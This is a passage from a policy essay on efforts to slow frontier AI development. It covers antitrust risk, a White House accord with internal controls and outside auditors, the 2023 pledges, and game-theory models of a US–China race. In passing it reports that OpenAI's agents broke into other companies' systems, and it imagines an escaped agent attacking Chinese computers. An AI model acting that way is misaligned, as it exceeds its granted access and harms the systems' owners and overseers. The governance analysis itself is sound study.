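The Sherman Act of 1890 bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company convicted under it can face a fine of $100 million or more, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release no new models for six months, customers could argue that the three had agreed not to compete.

Safety motives might not protect developers who agree to slow down from antitrust liability. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that a belief that competition is dangerous cannot justify an agreement to avoid it, and that anyone who wants an exception should ask Congress. A pact to slow AI because racing is dangerous would rest on a similar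 argument, although its supporters could try to distinguish a temporary limit on research from a ban on price competition.

The law has good reason to be suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting guilt. If the accusation was right, their agreement to slow down a technology harmed the public. Regulators examining an agreement to slow down AI would have to determine whether it protects the public or the companies' existing products.

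Even public offers to slow down together carry some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law, charged the coupon publisher Valassis with inviting a rival to collude. Valassis had told investors on a call how it would set prices if the rival cooperated. Amodei's appeal is much safer because it asks for government action and does not concern prices. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly lobby for a law, even one that would reduce competition, and *Pacing the Frontier* is a request of that kind.

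*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Developers could do this under public pressure, by agreement among themselves, through a single auditor they all hire, or because a law requires it. Alaga and Schuett thought the idea promising but singled out competition law as an obstacle. Pausing under public pressure or by law avoids most of this difficulty, since each company either decides for itself or obeys the government.

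According to ABC News, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before it worked on safety. He was right about the steps that one company can take by itself, such as pausing its own training or admitting evaluators, and competition law is no excuse for failing to take them. A private agreement on a joint limit would be risky under competition law, but the companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge their plan. Congress could also pass an exemption, which would protect them from private lawsuits as well.

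### The accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after the endorsements, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

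The accord's text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's "four layers of controls and audits". The table lists them beside the dates the companies accepted in December, when they met the White House's AI task force.

| Layer | What each company should do | Date accepted in December |
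|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemical threats, and keep them out of other people's systems | Announce a plan by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
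| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Board committee | Receive the reports of the other layers and make sure that someone acts on them | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The layers resemble the way banks check their own risk-taking. They would catch some honest mistakes, such as an unnoticed failure in a monitoring system. They would do less to stop a company from knowingly accepting a risk, because the reports go to members of its own board.

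webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the declaration that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is a different idea from the one the companies had endorsed two weeks earlier. Amodei had argued for common limits because one company's care cannot protect people from another company's model. The accord asks six companies to take care separately and contains no limit on how fast any of them may go, so in Gan's model it would leave the race as fast as before.

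The accord also had no deadlines at first, and it still has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. If a company publicly promised an audit and never hired an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to accuse it of deceiving consumers. But a company could avoid that charge by hiring an auditor and ignoring the advice.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks was content with it and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", although it did not ask them to slow down. Two weeks earlier, he had said that failing to slow down voluntarily would expose them as insincere.

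Basu summarizes the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". The companies continued with their commercial plans on the day of the signing. OpenAI presented products meant to let AI act more independently, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Reuters reported that Anthropic's plan for its share sale set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

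### From promises to deadlines

The White House's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The dates in the table followed on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The least demanding promise is that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could claim to have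 kept that promise even if its committee never met.

Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, and writes its own minimum standards. A strict auditor may therefore lose the contract to a more lenient one. In the nuclear industry, all the companies used the same inspectors, and each chief executive saw the other companies' scores. The AI companies could similarly compare audit results at their regular meetings if they were willing.

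Anthropic is furthest along with the third layer. METR's researchers had already worked inside the company and published findings in November, but Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators before the accord existed. OpenAI had also promised to admit evaluators, and its foundation already had a safety committee, though that committee may not be independent of the company. The main public sign of progress at Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX is that they accepted the December dates.

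### What became of the 2023 pledges

Five of the six signatories had made similar promises before. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House commitments of July 2023, and Nvidia joined that September. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting their weights from theft and publicly reporting what they could and could not do safely. The companies were supposed to keep these commitments until laws on the same subjects took effect.

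*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the 2025 study mentioned in the first section, scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was slightly above half. On the commitment to protect model weights, the companies averaged 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

That low figure probably overstates the neglect. A company has a strong selfish reason to protect an expensive model from theft, but it may not want to disclose how it does so. Since the study counted only public evidence, a company with excellent but undisclosed security would score the same as one with none. The range of scores is more informative, because it shows that companies that had signed the same text for the same government behaved very differently afterwards. The weakest performers faced no formal penalty.

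The 2026 accord improves on the earlier pledges by calling for an outside assessment of each company's controls and for board oversight. It is weaker on openness because it includes no promise to report publicly on each model. By February 2027, researchers may be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor, but learning whether the controls work would depend on what the companies choose to publish.

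### Money in the 2026 elections

Political spending can also show what companies and their leaders want. Leading the Future, a campaign fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who later signed the accord for OpenAI. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the fund $25 million in 2025. The fund favoured a single national framework for AI and opposed separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

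The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had put about $65 million into its own campaign funds, which supported state candidates friendly to the industry. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Before the summer, Anthropic spent money to support binding rules, while Meta and a leader of OpenAI spent money to defeat some of the people writing them. Congress had not passed a strong national law, so defeating the state laws would have left developers with few binding rules in the meantime, even if opponents of those laws sincerely wanted one strong national law instead of fifty different state laws.

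These donations are also a limited test of sincerity. Brockman gave as a private person. He and Meta had committed their money before OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in the summer, and either could have changed position since. Anthropic's gift was about 0.025 per cent of the $81 billion it later raised from investors, and less than the Brockmans gave to the other side.

### The six companies as a group

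By supporting Amodei's essay, the companies gave up little that they could not recover. Investors lost money when AI shares fell, but no executive had promised to accept a lower share price. The cost of audits will depend on their size. A nuclear inspection took about 20 people at least five weeks, but the accord sets no minimum for an AI audit, so one consultant could satisfy it by spending a week reading a company's policies. The larger sacrifices of 2026, such as OpenAI's 11 days without frontier training, were decisions by individual companies and went beyond anything the group agreed to.

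No legal order required the companies to sign, but they were under pressure. Congress was angry, and the president could make life difficult for them, as Anthropic had learned from the Pentagon. Refusing a public invitation to the White House would have been awkward for any of them. But the president was asking for less than several of them had said they wanted. Pressure may explain why they signed, but not why they jointly agreed to so little, since the accord allowed them to promise more.

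No one can yet tell whether the six companies would keep their promises if a rival broke them. All six made the same promises, and a company gives up almost no competitive advantage by having an internal team or an auditor. A harder test would come if an auditor advised one company to delay a model while its rivals were releasing theirs. The accord lets the company's board decide whether to delay, and gives the public no right to learn what the auditor advised.

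## The United States, China and restraint between states

Under the White House accord, six American companies made promises to a government that could still make those promises law. No such authority exists above the United States and China. If one broke a promise to slow down, the other could complain, restrict trade or speed up its own work, but no court could force either to keep its promises. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, therefore argues that a treaty has to enforce itself, meaning that each state must be better off joining and complying than staying out or cheating.

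### Why a state might deploy too early

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, models two states that can each deploy AGI at any time. Safety knowledge grows while they wait, but the first to deploy takes the prize.

Let π be the chance that the AI is safe, *V* its value, *D* the damage a disaster would do to each state and *I* the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the state that goes first expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other expects −(1 − π)*D*. The expected damage is the same for both, so going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*.

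Suppose, using invented numbers, that *V* is 60, *D* is 100 and *I* is 10, and that safety research halves the remaining risk every two years.

| Time spent on safety research | Chance that the AI is safe | Going first | Going second | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17% | −83 | −83 | −83 |
| 2 years | 50% | −30 | −50 | −40 |
| 4 years | 75% | 10 | −25 | −8 |
| 6 years | 88% | 30 | −13 | 9 |

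If deployment came after six years, a state with an even chance of going first could expect to gain. But its rival could move a day earlier and take the prize, so the state would plan to move earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date until about six months, when going first is no better than going second and both states expect to lose 83.

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of AI values at which a state deploys despite expecting a loss. After two years of research, the region covers any AI worth between 20 and 120. If the damage from a disaster doubled to 200, the region would run from 20 to 220, because a worse disaster raises the value an AI must have for deployment to be worthwhile but doesn't reduce the incentive to deploy first.

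A state may also rush because it thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium" and calculates it as the damage, *D*, multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of success. If the damage is 100 and a state gives itself a 50 per cent chance and its rival 45 per cent, the premium is 5, and the lowest value at which the state will deploy its AI falls from 20 to 10. If the damage is 200, it will deploy an AI worth nothing. The states most afraid of disaster then hurry the most, and a frightening accident could speed up the race.

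Remedies that might work within one country are difficult to apply between two. A state would wait until deployment benefited both sides if deploying without a safety certificate meant losing a deposit of 2*D*. Tan admits that nobody could afford this, and there is nobody to hold the deposit. Sharing the prize would work too, but in the two-year example the loser would need about 45 per cent of it and would have to trust the winner to pay. Monitoring reduces the pressure to race while both states know that neither is close to finishing. Near the end it may increase that pressure, since a state that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first.

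Tan concludes that voluntary agreements cannot solve the problem. The payoffs don't support so strong a conclusion, because the calculation compares only going first with going second. If both states could also wait, for a payoff of 0, then after two years a state that was sure of its rival's restraint would prefer to wait, since it would lose 30 by deploying. This makes the suicide region an assurance game. A state does better to wait if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to wait, and if the damage were 200, that threshold would fall to 20 per cent. The size of the disaster therefore matters to a state's choice unless the state is certain that its rival will deploy.

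### When the danger outweighs the prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, models a race in which both states may hold back. Each state chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. States moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first, but a state at the normal pace has a chance *x* of less than one half against one that accelerates.

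Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 20 per cent. The table gives one state's expected payoff at two levels of danger.

| Cost of the added danger | Both careful | Only the rival accelerates | Only this state accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 42 | 78 | 60 |
| 30 | 70 | 22 | 58 | 40 |

At a cost of 10, a state does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 30, it is an assurance game. The game changes from one to the other where *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the amount a state gains by accelerating alone, which is 18 in this example. This threshold falls if the prize for being first is smaller or if acceleration is less likely to decide the winner.

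Above that level, a state does better to be careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will also be careful is greater than 18/*c*. This threshold is 60 per cent when *c* is 30 and 20 per cent when *c* is 90. But if the rival accelerates, the danger exists anyway, so the state does better to accelerate too. The RAND report agrees with Tan on this last point.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, careful development may earn more, for example because customers get more reliable products. With a danger cost of 10, accelerating alone is worth 8 more than restraint. Careful development needs to earn only about 0.9 more a year to offset that advantage if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, but 8 more if the chance is 50 per cent. A government that believes AGI is near therefore has less reason to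 be patient, even if the danger is the same.

The model assumes that both states see the same danger and that each knows the other sees it. Abraham and colleagues expect both to keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. A private warning to one government would achieve little, because that government would still expect the other to race. Abraham and colleagues also want each side to be able to verify what the other does, because otherwise neither could punish a broken promise.

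### A weapons ban without inspectors

Abraham and colleagues mention the Biological Weapons Convention as a case of adversaries restraining themselves because of a shared danger, but its history is less encouraging. President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature. The country gave up little, since it had nuclear weapons and many of its officials doubted that biological weapons would be of much military use. The convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

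The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A leading scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

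Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their own work. American restraint was real, but it did not reassure the Soviets because they could not confirm it. In the 1990s negotiators tried to add inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn the secrets of its companies and biological defences. AI developers could make the same objection to foreign inspectors.

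### Why the ozone treaty worked

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Every country in the UN eventually joined, and the world has almost stopped producing CFCs. Barrett analyses this success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

The United States had an unusually easy decision. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country took part, the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion over the long run, mostly by preventing skin cancer. American restraint therefore did not depend on trusting other countries to join. Other countries had less to gain, and some could have profited by making CFCs for everyone else.

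Barrett gives much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade restrictions, which barred members from trading CFCs and some products containing them with countries outside the treaty. Suppose joining costs a country 6 more than it gains from its own cuts, and staying out loses it 0.5 in trade for each member. The country stays out if there are 10 members, because it loses only 5, but joins if there are 14, because it would lose 7. Each country that joins increases the loss for those still outside, so once more than 12 have joined, the rest join out of self-interest. The restrictions turned a free rider problem into an assurance game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. Countries still had to trust that enough others would, and the treaty dealt with this by taking effect only when countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

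Chemical companies could also sell substitutes, so they did not have to leave the business. From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries for the extra cost of switching. Cheating was hard to hide, since CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

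An AI treaty would lack some of these advantages. A slower AI system is no substitute for a faster one when a country wants to be ahead, and nobody can detect a training run by sampling the air. The nearest equivalent to the trade restrictions is control over advanced chips, but the United States already denies China many of them. Those controls would give China a reason to join a treaty only if joining ended them.

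### How far ahead the United States is

The size of the American lead depends on what one measures. On Epoch AI's index of many tests, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 when it came out on 23 October. An American model had first passed that level exactly six months earlier, according to a reader's comment in Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. In early December, Sebastian Raschka used a different set of tests and put Kimi about three months behind the best public American models. Public scores also leave out models that companies have not released.

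Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a lead in computing power matters more than a lead of a few months in research. The table compares the two.

| What is compared | American lead |
|---|---|
| Date of reaching Kimi's score on Epoch's index | 6 months |
| Points on that index in November, at the average rate of progress | About 10 months |
| Raschka's comparison of test scores | About 3 months |
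| Total computing power for AI | About 9 to 1 |
| Computing power of one leading lab and its Chinese counterpart | About 3.5 to 1 |
| Speed of research in those two labs if their AI is equally capable | About 1.9 to 1 |

Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. But on Parrack's figures, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's pace with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety. Parrack adds that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run far more copies. If China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 17 times as much left as China for its economy and armed forces.

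Rules that only require safety work would set a country back in the race much less than a slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent.

Chinese labs have stayed much closer to American labs than China's chips would suggest. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's chips will supply only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed this close partly through smuggling and by using American chips in foreign data centres. Parrack warns that China could also erase America's lead overnight by stealing a model, and thinks a slower pace would give American labs time to improve their security.

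A slower pace might even preserve the lead if Chinese labs learn mainly from the American models they can use. *America First* suggests that holding back public releases could in that case slow both countries, but calls this speculation. Nobody has measured how much each Chinese model depends on American ones.

### A hotline, but no wider cooperation

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, two weeks after the heads of the American labs called for a slower pace. The two governments agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold further talks on the technology's risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

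A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an escaped AI agent attacked Chinese computers from an American data centre, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. But a hotline does not limit what either side builds, and each government can choose what to report.

The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence". The Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls the technology AI. The difference is trivial, but it suggests that the two governments would struggle to agree on harder questions, such as which training runs to forbid.

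*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control. A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down wider cooperation and instead promoted the voluntary accord among American companies.

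Britain is trying to bring more countries in. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but it has no power to enforce what its members agree. None of this would limit how fast AI is developed, although Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Independent checks could be the most valuable part if the United States and China both gave the checkers access.

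### What China says and does

In official documents, China supports international rules for AI more strongly than the White House does. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which China offered to host in Shanghai. A government-backed safety framework, revised that September, lists loss of human control among the risks. China gave up little by making these statements, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that slow the leader.

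The RAND report suggests that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced model first. This fits the State Council's August 2025 target of more than 70 per cent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. If that is China's priority, it would lose less than the United States from a limit on frontier training. But Chinese labs keep releasing models close to the American frontier, and adoption at home does not rule out a secret military project.

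Some Chinese AI developers describe the same pressure to race as their American counterparts. In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a personal blog that slowing down would be pointless because other companies would develop their models anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race", he wrote (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He added that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu does not speak for the Chinese government, but American executives express similar distrust of China.

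Judged by the four tests from the first section, neither government has yet shown restraint in AI. The hotline was voluntary but required almost no sacrifice. Neither state has given up a model or a training run that its rival then matched, so nobody knows whether either would keep such a promise. American export controls reduce American chip makers' sales, but their purpose is to slow China. Outsiders can check American developers a little through embedded evaluators and published reports, but they know less about what Chinese developers do internally.

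### Slowing down by no more than the lead

People who want the United States to develop AI faster often argue that a slowdown would let China take the lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives whose companies benefit from this claim have promoted it. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Executives who benefit from the claim can still be right, so it has to be judged on its merits.

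Amodei accepts part of it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his September essay as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead. He expects the projects to take risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". If the projects avoided disaster, he expects they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* also argues that democracies must lead.

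This is partly Tan's saviour motive, since Amodei expects American developers to be safer than Chinese ones. That belief became harder to defend over the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. There is no comparable evidence about Chinese labs, so nobody can say whether American developers are safer or by how much.

The military argument is also incomplete. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a better model would lead to military domination. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained units, and a lead of a few months may disappear with the next release. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing assumes AI could give one superpower a decisive advantage over all others, an assumption that needs its own defence. But if AI can do AI research, even a short lead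 might grow quickly, so Amodei's fear is not unreasonable.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries. That is true, but it does not show that China is harmless, and Taiwan has particular reason to worry about Chinese military power. The race could itself cause a conflict. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Tan's model predicts this danger near the end of a race. The loyalty to one's own side that evolutionary theorists call parochial altruism could make such a conflict harder to stop.

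Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But estimates of the US lead over China in models range from about three to ten months, so under his own limit the United States could not slow down for that long without China's help. On Parrack's argument about computing power, the United States would have more time, but only if export controls hold and nobody steals the models.

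### When the lead is too short

The AI Futures Project draws a different conclusion from the short lead. Lifland wants many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China, and he thinks an early pause would show Beijing that the United States was serious. Under his plan, if talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing.

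How much a short delay helps depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50 per cent today. If research halves the risk every two years, as in the example from Tan's model, a six-month delay lowers it to 42 per cent and a five-year delay lowers it to 9 per cent. If research halves the risk every six months, a six-month delay lowers it to 25 per cent. Amodei is more hopeful about safety research than Lifland, which explains much of their disagreement about China.

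A pause also has to produce a deal before the lead runs out. Nearly two and a half years passed between Nixon's announcement and the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, and about the same time between the first ozone treaty and the Montreal Protocol. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union moved faster after June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within two months the three countries had signed a treaty banning such tests. But they had been negotiating since 1958, and each could detect the others' atmospheric tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections.

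An AI agreement might likewise begin with what outsiders can see. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that one country can use alone and methods that need the other's cooperation. Satellites can find large data centres and their power supplies, and chip makers know roughly how many advanced chips they have sold. Smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres make it harder to estimate how many chips a country is using. Satellites cannot show whether a data centre is serving customers or training a new model, so inspectors or monitoring devices would have to go inside. Better algorithms, which let a developer do more with the same chips, would be even harder to detect.

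China would also need a reason to sign. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle its progress. On Barrett's reasoning, the threat would work only if a deal would remove it. In his November essay Amodei favours coordination with China on safety but also "holding the line on export controls". Keeping the controls would protect the American lead, but Washington could not then offer to relax them, which is its most valuable concession.

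According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), Amodei thinks a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubts that it would last. Lifland is more willing to stop first and see whether a halt would last. Neither can know how China would respond, because no American government has yet offered it a joint halt.
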